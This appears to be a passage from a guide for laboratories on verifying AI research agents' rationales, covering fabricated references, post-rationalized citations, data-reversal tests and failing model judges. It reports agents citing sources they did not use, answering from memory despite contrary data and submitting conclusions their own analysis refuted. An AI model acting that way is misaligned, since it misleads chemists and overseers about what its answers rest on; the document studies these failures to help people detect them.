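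*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% when models are asked to produce references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate across all responses, but it answered only about half the time. If a model declines 50 of 100 requests and invents 10 references, its fabrication rate is 10% of all responses but 20% of the references a chemist receives, so buyers should ask for both figures.

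Finding the same reference in another paper's bibliography doesn't prove that it is real. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. Asking a second model whether the paper exists doesn't prove it either. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) recommends checking each reference against an index of actual publications.

### Does the passage support the claim?

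The morpholine procedure's 95% yield supports the choice of solvent, although the procedure used a different amine. The citation is real, and it's true that triethylamine captures the HCl, but the procedure doesn't support that claim because a yield under one set of conditions can't show what the base did. A source for the claim would need to compare runs with and without the base, or at least explain the mechanism, as the University of Saskatchewan's textbook section does.

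This mistake is easy to miss because a single link at the end of a sentence seems to cover everything in it. Each claim should have its own citation, and the checker should read the cited passage itself, not just the abstract. The checker should ask whether that passage alone is enough to accept the claim, and note any differences in substrate, scale or temperature. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) similarly treats support for the specific facts as its strictest check, because a source can exist and be on topic without supporting them.

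Two measures summarise the results for a whole answer:

precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

recall = claims with a supporting citation / claims that need one

If a rationale makes four claims that need a source and cites good sources for two of them, its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%. A developer who reports only precision can therefore make a sparsely cited answer look well supported. In earlier results that Rao and colleagues review, 78–94% of research agents' citations were accurate on one benchmark, and the best score for citation quality on another was 65%.

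Errors often arise as information passes between agents. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare each agent's sentences with the material that this agent received, and sort the errors into four kinds:

- **Hallucination:** the agent's inputs don't support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the support comes from input that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
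- **Insufficient citations:** the agent kept some of the necessary citations and dropped others.

One method traces a faulty sentence in the final report back through the agents until it finds one that introduced an error. Suppose one agent copies the morpholine procedure correctly and a second notes "95% with triethylamine in dichloromethane". The orchestrator, the agent that writes the final report, turns this into "triethylamine captures the HCl" and keeps the link. The method would count that sentence as a hallucination by the orchestrator, even though it is true, because nothing in the orchestrator's inputs supports it.

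Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems on 20 general research queries. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, and about 70% of those were citation errors. This figure can miss mistakes by earlier agents, because each error is attributed to the last agent that made a mistake on the sentence. AI-Q's researcher agent, which writes notes from several documents at once, made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled, compared with 3.8% for the component that extracts snippets from one document at a time.

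Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the snippets instead of the notes. On 50 test queries, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by a similar amount. The standard errors on recall are about four points, so part of the gain may be due to chance, but both changes are easy to make. A laboratory can also use the first one when reading the system's output, by asking it to show the original passage beside every claim.

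### What retrieval from a fixed collection changes

OpenScholar, built by the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, answers scientific questions. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), it searches 45 million open-access papers, passes relevant excerpts to a model trained to synthesise them, and cites the papers. A system that cites only items from a known collection can't invent a source, so there is little need to check whether its sources exist.

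Retrieval also appears to help ensure that citations support the claims they accompany. UW-Madison Data Science's *OpenScholar* reports that GPT-4o fabricated 78–90% of its citations, whereas OpenScholar's citation accuracy was on par with that of human experts. GPT-4o is a 2024 model that had to cite from memory, so this comparison mostly shows the value of retrieval. Sixteen experts with PhD-level training took part in the evaluation. OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the experts' own about 50–70% of the time, according to Nature Asia (2026), but the bottom of that range is a tie, and a helpful answer can still be wrong. OpenScholar's developers say that such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

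Retrieval doesn't guarantee that the model uses what it retrieves. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots' answers mix evidence from cited pages, evidence from pages they found but didn't cite, and knowledge from training.

### Did the model rely on the passage?

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, define a faithful citation. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Let s be a statement, A the set of retrieved documents and aⱼ the document cited. The citation is faithful if

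- aⱼ is in A,
- aⱼ supports s, and
- aⱼ had a causal effect on s.

If a model uses its training to state that acyl chlorides are used with triethylamine, and only then looks for a retrieved procedure that mentions both, the citation meets the first two conditions but not the third. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

The definition implies that, if the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant material shouldn't change which document the model cites. Wallat and colleagues tested this by taking a few words from a cited statement, adding them to another document and asking the model again. Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when that document was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it was a random document. They didn't run the same comparison without the added words, so it isn't clear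 how many of these citations the words caused.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that control:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. A program finds the four consecutive words of a sentence with the most letters and appends them to a passage that the sentence didn't cite.
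3. The model answers again. The program finds the matching sentence and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

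The attributable rate is the share of citations that the added words caused:

Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

Here "planted" means that the passage contains the four words, and "control" means that it doesn't.

| Passage that received the words | Question set | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | NQ | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0 points |
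| | QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1 points |
| | HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8 points |
| | RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | NQ | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points |

The zeros follow from the design because removing the four words restores the original input. The model always gives the same answer to the same input, so it again leaves that passage uncited.

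The last row shows why the control matters. When the words went into a passage that the answer already cited elsewhere, the model cited that passage in 79–90% of cases, depending on the question set. Without the added words, the figure was 100%, because the test had selected passages that the answer cited. Without that comparison, the 79–90% could be mistaken for evidence of widespread post-rationalization. That figure counts a citation anywhere in the answer, but when Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the matching sentence, they did find an effect, of 10.6 to 19.7 points.

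They also tested three search agents trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct final answers. The agents' rates differed from the original model's by −1.6 to +4.3 points. None was detectably better, and one, R-Search, was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, so smaller improvements remain possible. Training probably didn't produce a detectable improvement because, as with the fabricated functional groups discussed earlier, a reward for the answer doesn't depend on the text around it. However, the agents had learned to run their own searches, and here they had to work from five fixed passages.

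All four models have about 7 billion parameters, and the questions were general knowledge, so the 14% shouldn't be applied to a frontier model citing chemistry papers. Also, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to cite where the statement appears, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. The model may have taken the answer from the Ledger article, then chosen the citation by matching words. The test therefore shows that a model can cite the wrong passage, but not that its answer came from memory.

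Evidence from inside a model is consistent with this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) swapped an 8-billion-parameter model's internal signals between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. They found that the decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing. They didn't trace how the model produced its answer, so they couldn't establish that citing and answering are separate processes.

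### Changing the passage instead

Changing the fact in the source is a more direct way to find out where a claim came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages. If the model then gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original, it had used its memory. In six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory. The four larger models cited sources for 89–100% of these claims, about as often as for their other claims.

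For the triethylamine case, a tester could change "dichloromethane" to "ethyl acetate" throughout the morpholine procedure and ask which solvent it used. If the model still answers dichloromethane and cites the procedure, it isn't reporting what the passage contains. Three details from Abbas and colleagues are worth copying:

- The edit has to cover titles as well as text. When Abbas and colleagues missed the titles, their rates roughly doubled, because models could still read the true value there.
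- The false value should be plausible. One model kept to its memory in 4.6% of cases when the date moved by 2–5 years, but in 16.3% when it moved by more than a century.
- Objections need their own category. The largest model often gave the altered value and added that the source seemed wrong, which is what a chemist would want.

Abbas and colleagues also found that an automated support checker couldn't distinguish claims made from memory from claims based on the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes. That may well happen in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edits had removed the model's value from the cited passages. A good checker should have flagged the claim as unsupported. The result is therefore also a reason for caution about automated support checks, especially for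 numbers.

Asking the model what it relied on is quicker but less dependable. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had eleven frontier models end each answer by naming the information it depended on. They tested a piece of information by removing it and asking four more times. They counted it as influential if the model repeated its original answer at most once, and as not influential if it did so at least three times. When a user's suggestion was influential, nine of the models named it in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5.5 named it in 55%, but also in 23% of cases where it was not influential. Training on the results of such removals made four small open models much more accurate about what they had relied on, including on passages that argued for a wrong answer.

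A laboratory can apply the same removal rule to its sources, including the uncited ones. In one case from *ProvenAI* (2026), the answer cited exactly the right two documents, but one of them had little influence. Removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. The tester should also remove sources that agree as a set, as with the overlapping symptoms in the medical questions.

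A citation that a chemist has read and found sound doesn't always need these tests. Whether the system relies on its sources matters more when a group expects its recommendations to reflect changes in those sources. If someone corrected the procedure's yield from 95% to 45%, a model that cites the procedure but answers from memory would go on recommending the same conditions.

### Does the wider literature agree?

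A citation can pass all three checks even if it reports the only favourable result among many. Models may also cite well-known work disproportionately. Earlier research reviewed by Rao and colleagues found that 90% of the real references that models produced were among the 10% most-cited papers, so a model could easily omit an obscure report of a failure.

The chemist should therefore run a separate search that does not start from the model's references and that includes terms that would turn up contrary results, such as "low yield" or the names of competing bases. For each result, the chemist records the substrate, conditions and yield, and whether it comes from an independent group. If a model writes the summary, someone should check it against the papers, because *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* warns that a summary may reflect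 the model's training rather than the retrieved papers.

A meta-analysis can combine the results of studies that use the same methods and measure how consistent those results are. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* points out that this is difficult when methods differ, because there may be no common scale. Reaction yields often have this problem. The 95% yield with morpholine and the 86% yield with DIPEA come from different amines, so the nine-point gap is almost no evidence about which base is better. Judging how much such differences matter usually takes an expert, whose role a later section covers.

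A chemist who checked only the morpholine procedure would have found a sound precedent for the benzylamine reaction, but no warning about using triethylamine with the fragile isoxazole acyl chloride. Even a careful search can miss such warnings, because chemists publish failed reactions less often than successful ones, and a collection of open-access papers leaves out work behind paywalls.

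## Testing whether the conclusion follows the data

Suppose a chemist gives an agent a spreadsheet of 96 amide reactions and asks which of four bases gave the highest yields. The agent loads the file, averages the yields for each base and answers triethylamine. The model may have based its answer on the averages, or it may have recalled the usual base from memory and would have given the same answer whatever the file contained. In both cases, the code and the averages in its rationale would be real.

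*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to choose which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a dataset from human tendon. Zhang and Li had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data file. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing, called it "the only option left" and chose it. The benchmark, which compares answers with a fixed key, gave the agent full marks.

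### Why a single run cannot settle the question

Zhang and Li prove that nobody can establish from one run whether the answer depends on the data:

1. Take the complete record of a run on the original file, including the code, the outputs and the answer.
2. Imagine two agents that both produce exactly this record from that file.
3. Let them differ only when the file changes. If someone swaps the yields of triethylamine and DIPEA, one agent switches to DIPEA and the other still answers triethylamine.
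4. An evaluator who sees only the original run receives the same material from both agents and has to give them the same score, although only one of them follows the data.

The proof applies equally to a program, a model judge and an expert chemist. The record is still useful, because someone who knows that agents of this kind usually follow their own calculations can reasonably guess that this one did too. But learning how such agents usually behave requires changing the data and rerunning the agents, much as earlier tests changed a stated reason or a cited passage.

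### Three versions of every file

A change to the data is informative only if the tester knows what the right response would be. Zhang and Li therefore chose a reference statistic for each question and registered it in advance. For the spreadsheet, it could be the mean yield for each base. They then made three edited versions of every file, which would look like this for the yields:

| Version | Edit | What the statistic gives | Right response |
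|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Shuffle the rows and rename the wells | Triethylamine, as before | Keep the answer |
| Withdrawn | Delete every triethylamine row | No value for triethylamine | State that the data cannot decide |
| Reversed | Swap the yields of triethylamine and DIPEA | DIPEA | Answer DIPEA |

In the PECAM1 question, the statistic was each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. For the reversed version, Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells. They recomputed the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. The null version, which shuffles the rows, is a control. If shuffling changed an agent's answers as often as reversing the evidence did, the agent would simply be inconsistent.

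Traces of the original data can spoil the test. During development, one agent discovered a swap because a compressed file still contained the old file name. The single-cell files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li removed these and passed every file, including the unedited ones, through the same program. A laboratory that edits a spreadsheet should look for hidden sheets, saved charts and comments, and start each run in a new session without web access.

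### Evidence-grounded accuracy

The results for the original, withdrawn and reversed versions combine into one measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA):

EGA = P[a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′]

E is the original data, W the withdrawn version and R the reversed one. The agent's answer is a, the correct answer is c, and the answer that the reversed data support is c′. flag(W) means the agent states that the question cannot be answered from the withdrawn data. The agent earns credit only if it is right on the original data, reacts when the evidence is withdrawn, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. An agent that guessed at random among four options would score 1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or about 5%.

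Suppose a chemist asks the question about bases for ten different amides, each with its own spreadsheet. Triethylamine is the correct answer every time, and the agent gets nine right.

| Questions | Original data | Triethylamine rows deleted | Yields swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Triethylamine | Says the data cannot decide | DIPEA | Derived |
| 5–6 | Triethylamine | Triethylamine, no warning | DIPEA | Eliminated |
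| 7–8 | Triethylamine | Triethylamine, no warning | Triethylamine | Recalled |
| 9 | Triethylamine | Says the data cannot decide | Triethylamine | Reacts to withdrawal only |
| 10 | DIPEA | Not needed | Not needed | Wrong |

The accuracy is 90% and the EGA is 40%. In questions 5 and 6, the agent probably chose the fourth base by elimination, because the other three had done badly. That reasoning uses the data, but it works only because one of the options is guaranteed to be right. In questions 7 and 8, nothing in the file affected the answer.

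These labels describe patterns of answers, and Zhang and Li note that they don't show the reasoning behind those answers. An agent might examine the swapped yields, decide that someone had mixed up the columns and keep its answer. It would get the same label as an agent that never compared the bases. The measure is also lenient about withdrawal, because an agent that switches to another base without giving a warning counts as having reacted. A strict version of EGA requires the warning.

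On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs gave the right answer with the original data. The answer was derived in three runs, reached by elimination in two and recalled in eleven, so accuracy was 100% and EGA was 19%.

### What the agents did

Zhang and Li used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published single-cell studies, which measure gene activity in individual cells. Each model in the table answered every question three times. In the no-data condition, models received only the question and some background on the study.

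| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without, and their EGA was 41%. Shuffling the files changed their answers no more often than running the same file twice, so random variation doesn't explain the gap. After a reversal, they followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

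Haiku has the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, which might suggest that more knowledgeable models rely less on data, but six agents are too few to establish that. Part of Haiku's lead also comes from changing its answer after evidence was withdrawn, without mentioning that it was missing. On the strict version of EGA, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

Zhang and Li tested whether the agents had kept their answers because they couldn't analyse the data well enough. In ten questions about genes, they replaced each gene's name with a code, both in the files and in the text. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With data it barely changed, from 94% to 91%, so the agents could do the analysis. With the names hidden, they followed reversed data in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their EGA rose from 39% to 69%.

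This is good evidence that knowledge of the genes competed with the data, though one result fits less well. With the real names, agents followed reversed data in 62% of runs on questions they had answered correctly without data and in 57% of runs on the others. Competition from memory should have produced the opposite pattern. But the two groups contain different questions, which may vary in other ways, while the coded names changed one feature of the same questions. The codes also removed any good reason to distrust the reversed data, because an agent can't call a result biologically odd without knowing which gene it concerns.

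A laboratory can easily repeat this test by labelling the bases B1 to B4 and leaving the key with a colleague. The file must also omit structures, molecular weights and catalogue numbers, any of which would identify the base. The coded version shouldn't replace the normal one, because an agent that is told which bases were used can apply chemistry to catch mistakes, such as a yield above 100% caused by leftover base in the product. If the two versions lead to different answers, a chemist should look at the data.

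### How far the figures carry

The sample is small, and resampling the 18 questions gives a 95% interval of 39% to 80% for how often Opus follows reversed data. The questions are also unusual. Only 22 of BAISBench's 193 questions could be decided by a single statistic, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer. Many of the remaining 18 have textbook answers. Agents got 96% of the marker-gene questions right without any data, but they would have less to recall about an unpublished set of yields.

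On four synthetic genetics problems from another benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, the Claude agents' answers changed as they should after a reversal in 53% of runs, about as often as two runs on identical data agreed (47%). In one case, Opus estimated a difference of 1.87 between two groups. When Zhang and Li swapped the groups, its estimate became −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so the grader gave it zero both times. The agent followed the data but did the analysis badly, and a chemist would fix that problem differently from one caused by an agent ignoring the file.

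The multiple-choice format is another limitation, because agents must pick an option even when the evidence has been withdrawn and no option is right. Agents could say in a separate field that the data didn't support an answer, and they did so in 35% of the Claude runs. In 84% of those, they still picked the original answer, which is a sensible guess when they have to choose. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", agents chose it in 57% of withdrawn cases and never with the original data. In the withdrawn cases, the credit they received for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%, but after a reversal it fell only from 30% to 21%. The forced choice therefore explains much of the agents' behaviour when the evidence is withdrawn, but little of it when the evidence is reversed.

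### When is it reasonable to distrust the data?

Some of the agents had good reason to keep their answers when the reversed data contradicted established science, just as a chemist would doubt a reported yield of 140%. RHO is the gene for the light-sensing protein in the eye's rod cells, but one reversed file showed it as most active in cone cells. Sonnet noticed this, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and still answered rods, as many biologists would have.

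Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, sets out the standard rule for weighing a familiar explanation F against a new one N, given data D:

log [P(N | D) / P(F | D)] = log [P(D | N) / P(D | F)] + log [P(N) / P(F)]

The last term is what the researcher believed beforehand, and the term before it is the strength of the data. Suppose one file in 100 has two columns swapped. Then even if F is true, the data will seem to support N about 1% of the time, so they can favour N by a factor of at most about 100, however many cells or reactions the file contains. If a biologist thought beforehand that F was 1,000 times more likely, F is still 10 times more likely after seeing the data, and a labelling error is the better explanation. A chemist who favoured triethylamine over DIPEA by only 4 to 1 should now favour DIPEA by 25 to 1.

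*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the related point that an observation may change confidence in a method or data source without changing the theory. It also asks the system to record how its conclusion depends on prior beliefs. Most of Zhang and Li's agents did not do this, and most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types. Reasonable distrust therefore explains some of the failures but probably not most of them. Zhang and Li add that the agents questioned measurements selectively, when the measurements contradicted the expected answer.

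The remedy is to ask the agent for the answer that the supplied data support, the answer it believes after considering everything else, and a reason for any difference. Some evidence suggests that agents can report such a difference. Zhang and Li asked every agent how well the data supported its answer. After the evidence was reversed, agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs that followed the new evidence, compared with 13% of those that kept the old answer. A chemist who sees "partially supports" next to a confident recommendation should ask what else the agent based it on.

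Chauhan gave an agent data from simulated worlds with slightly altered physical laws. In one of them, drag grew with speed to the power of 1.6. The agent estimated a power of about 1.54 but reported the familiar law, in which drag is proportional to speed, because that law is simpler. The familiar law predicted new data within the permitted error, so a test of its predictions would not have exposed the mistake. When gravity was altered, the agent abandoned Newton's law and found the new one in four of five runs. The study is unfinished, with 22 of 60 planned trials graded, and only two of those used the familiar laws. It therefore can't show that familiarity caused the errors.

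### Why model judges rewarded the wrong response

Laboratories that can't read every analysis may have a model judge grade them. Zhang and Li gave two judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, the question, the benchmark's answer and a shortened record of each run. They then measured how well the judges' scores separated the runs that followed reversed data from those that didn't:

AUC = P(follower scores higher) + ½ P(equal scores)

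A judge that always prefers the run that followed the data has an AUC of 1, and one that can't tell the difference has 0.5. The Opus judge's AUC was 0.12 and the GPT judge's was 0.10, so both usually preferred the run that had ignored the change. The benchmark's own score had an AUC of 0.11.

A run that correctly followed the swapped values looked wrong to the judges because they had the original answer and nobody had told them that the data had changed. An exact-match score would almost inevitably make the same mistake, but the judges could also read the analysis. When Zhang and Li deleted the diseased cells that one question asked about, agents in three systems reported that the cells were missing and gave the expected answer anyway. The Opus judge scored each of them 7 out of 10.

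Zhang and Li then told the judges that matching the reference was not enough and that an answer unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low. The AUC rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT, and the three runs with missing cells dropped to 3 out of 10. This only partly fixed the problem. The judges still gave too much credit to some answers whose evidence was missing, and the Opus judge gave only 3 out of 10 to the genetics run whose estimate had changed sign as it should. No human experts checked the judges' grades.

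A laboratory rarely has an answer key, but it often gives the judge something similar, such as the result the group expects. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that one false note saying an expert had already reached a verdict overturned up to 40% of judges' correct verdicts, even though these judges could use tools to check the evidence themselves. Leaving expectations and earlier opinions out of the prompt is safer.

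Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Zhang and Li's two judges ranked the runs similarly (a correlation of 0.91), although both had the same fault. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports judges that agreed with themselves 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. Comparing judges with people gives better evidence. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts relabelled a sample of the judges' decisions without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the judges about as often as with one another. But this check can miss the fault if the sample contains few cases in which the data contradict the expected answer.

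A more direct check is to plant the fault. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs by a simulated customer-support agent, introduced one error into each copy, and calculated

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A judge can look better than it is if its false alarms on clean originals are not counted. One judge, given only the customer's request and the final reply, flagged 34–76% of faults across four types that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so its paired discrimination was zero. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. It still missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi added to the replies, so asking a judge for one kind of check can leave another undone.

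Faults in research are harder to find. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted errors in the work of agents that search for information and write reports. No judge scored the original above the faulty copy in more than 55% of cases overall, and judges did especially badly at verifying evidence. Equal scores counted as failures, so a result near 50% often means that the fault didn't change the score, not that the judge was guessing.

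A group can test its own judge with a few dozen pairs of analyses, one based on the spreadsheet and the other written without regard to it. If the judge doesn't usually rate the first higher, its scores aren't a useful measure of grounding.

### Evidence in longer investigations

Each question so far had one dataset and one answer. In a longer investigation, an agent can ignore evidence each time it gets a new result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, such as simulating materials, planning syntheses and identifying unknown compounds. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26%.

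In one trace, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum of that ester had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had one from three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester, explaining that simulations can contain errors. That may be true, but the model had no specific evidence of an error here, and it never proposed an alternative that fitted the measurement.

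The overall percentages are harder to interpret. They come from a sample of 626 traces, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled. It marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and judgement, and drew links between them. Evidence counted as ignored if no link led from it to a later hypothesis or conclusion. Several features of this method could inflate the 68%:

- Every tool output counts as evidence, even a list of files, and one unused output is enough for a trace to count. The rate was 82% in routine computational work and 60% in investigations that required hypotheses.
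- The labeller had instructions to leave out a link if it was uncertain, and each missing link can make evidence look unused.
- Models that do more have more opportunities to leave something unused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best and made the most tool calls, yet its rate was 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Three experts reviewed the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. This supports the labels and links that the model supplied, but it is much weaker evidence about the links it left out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models studied. The others were GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-OSS-120B (2025), so none of the results describe current frontier models.

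The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three out of four refutations. A more informative figure is the share of traces containing a contradiction that the agent never resolved, which was 23% for Claude and 24% for GPT-4o.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds, the software that prompts a model and runs its tools, can't repair these failures. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, and neither made the model record its hypotheses or what would change them.

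### A log of hypotheses and beliefs

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold that does, partly in response to those findings. It is called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. For the spreadsheet of yields, it would work like this:

1. The agent registers the hypothesis that triethylamine gives higher yields than DIPEA, a result that it predicts, and a probability, say 0.6.
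2. It analyses the file and attaches the result as evidence for or against the hypothesis. It also certifies that the analysis was sound.
3. It states a new probability, say 0.15, and gives a reason. The system rejects any change that has no certified evidence attached.
4. It marks the hypothesis as refuted, which the system allows only at 0.2 or below. Marking it as supported requires at least 0.8. A hypothesis that the agent can't test further goes into a third category, with an explanation.

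The log only accepts additions. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. Someone who controls the whole system could still recalculate all the later codes, so a laboratory should keep a copy of the latest code elsewhere.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces prefers, and why. In one run, the agent's belief in a textbook-style explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Its belief in a refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and it then looked for a different explanation. Anyone can follow these changes in the log, which would be difficult with an ordinary trace. They also compared the protocol with an agent that planned its work in the usual way, running each three times. The planning agent never recorded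 a change of belief, but it had no tool for doing so. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the agent uses the protocol when it is available, and doesn't show that the protocol leads to more accurate conclusions.

The log can prove that a prediction came before the result and that nobody secretly changed it afterwards. But the agent chooses the stated probability and certifies its own evidence, so the log can't establish that the evidence is sound or that the probability reflects what drove the agent's decisions. The log also doesn't show what the agent left out. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but attached none of the results. A reviewer should therefore compare the log with the full list of tool calls.

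The thresholds are also less demanding than they look. The agent gave hypotheses merged from earlier ones an average starting probability of 0.81, already above the level required for support. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 was eventually supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have judged these hypotheses well or may not have tested them severely enough. They suggest that programs or an independent agent check the evidence. *EvoSCM* (2026) takes a related approach, recording hypotheses, predictions and evidence in an explicit causal model that the agent revises as results arrive.

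A tester can check such a log from outside with a reversed file like Zhang and Li's, by swapping the yields of triethylamine and DIPEA and running the agent again from the start. If the agent again records a high probability that triethylamine is better, and gives no reason to doubt the file, then the recorded belief doesn't depend on the data, even though the log is complete and well ordered.

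## Having experts review the recommendation

A chemist who reads the triethylamine rationale can spot problems that the earlier checks would miss, such as a by-product that will be hard to separate from this particular amide. The chemist's approval shows only that someone with suitable training looked for faults and found none, so its value depends on how often such reviewers find the faults that exist. Many groups would still treat that approval as the final check before laboratory work.

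### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured this using long research reports written by three AI systems. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published as first author, then picked the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. Huang and colleagues sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring claims that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful.

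Among the 621 claims, they hid 143 whose answers they already knew. Of these, 23 were true and 120 contained a planted error of one of three kinds:

- Collection errors, such as swapping two papers so that each gets credit for the other's finding.
- Analysis errors, such as turning one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells into one per 300.
- Generalisation errors, such as promoting persistence from one of several factors in language learners' scores to the main one.

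The specialists knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them. Working alone, they judged 87 of the 143 claims (60.8%) correctly, although they reported high confidence.

In the next three rounds, the specialists acted as auditors. An AI agent checked the same claims, and where its verdict differed from the current one, the specialist compared the evidence for both and kept the better-supported verdict. The specialists didn't know how good each agent was.

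| Round | Agent whose verdicts the specialists audited | Correct on hidden claims | Claims needing work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | A general search agent using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, a purpose-built checker, using GPT-4.1 | About 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval using GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable when they audit than when they label claims once and alone. The improvement is large, and the audits together took about half as much time as the first round. But three features of the study affect how widely the figures apply.

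One limitation is the small number of specialists. Fifteen reports at three per specialist implies five specialists, one for each field. Resampling the reports gave a 95% interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points for the gain in the last round, but reports checked by the same person aren't independent, and the interval doesn't account for how results might differ with other specialists.

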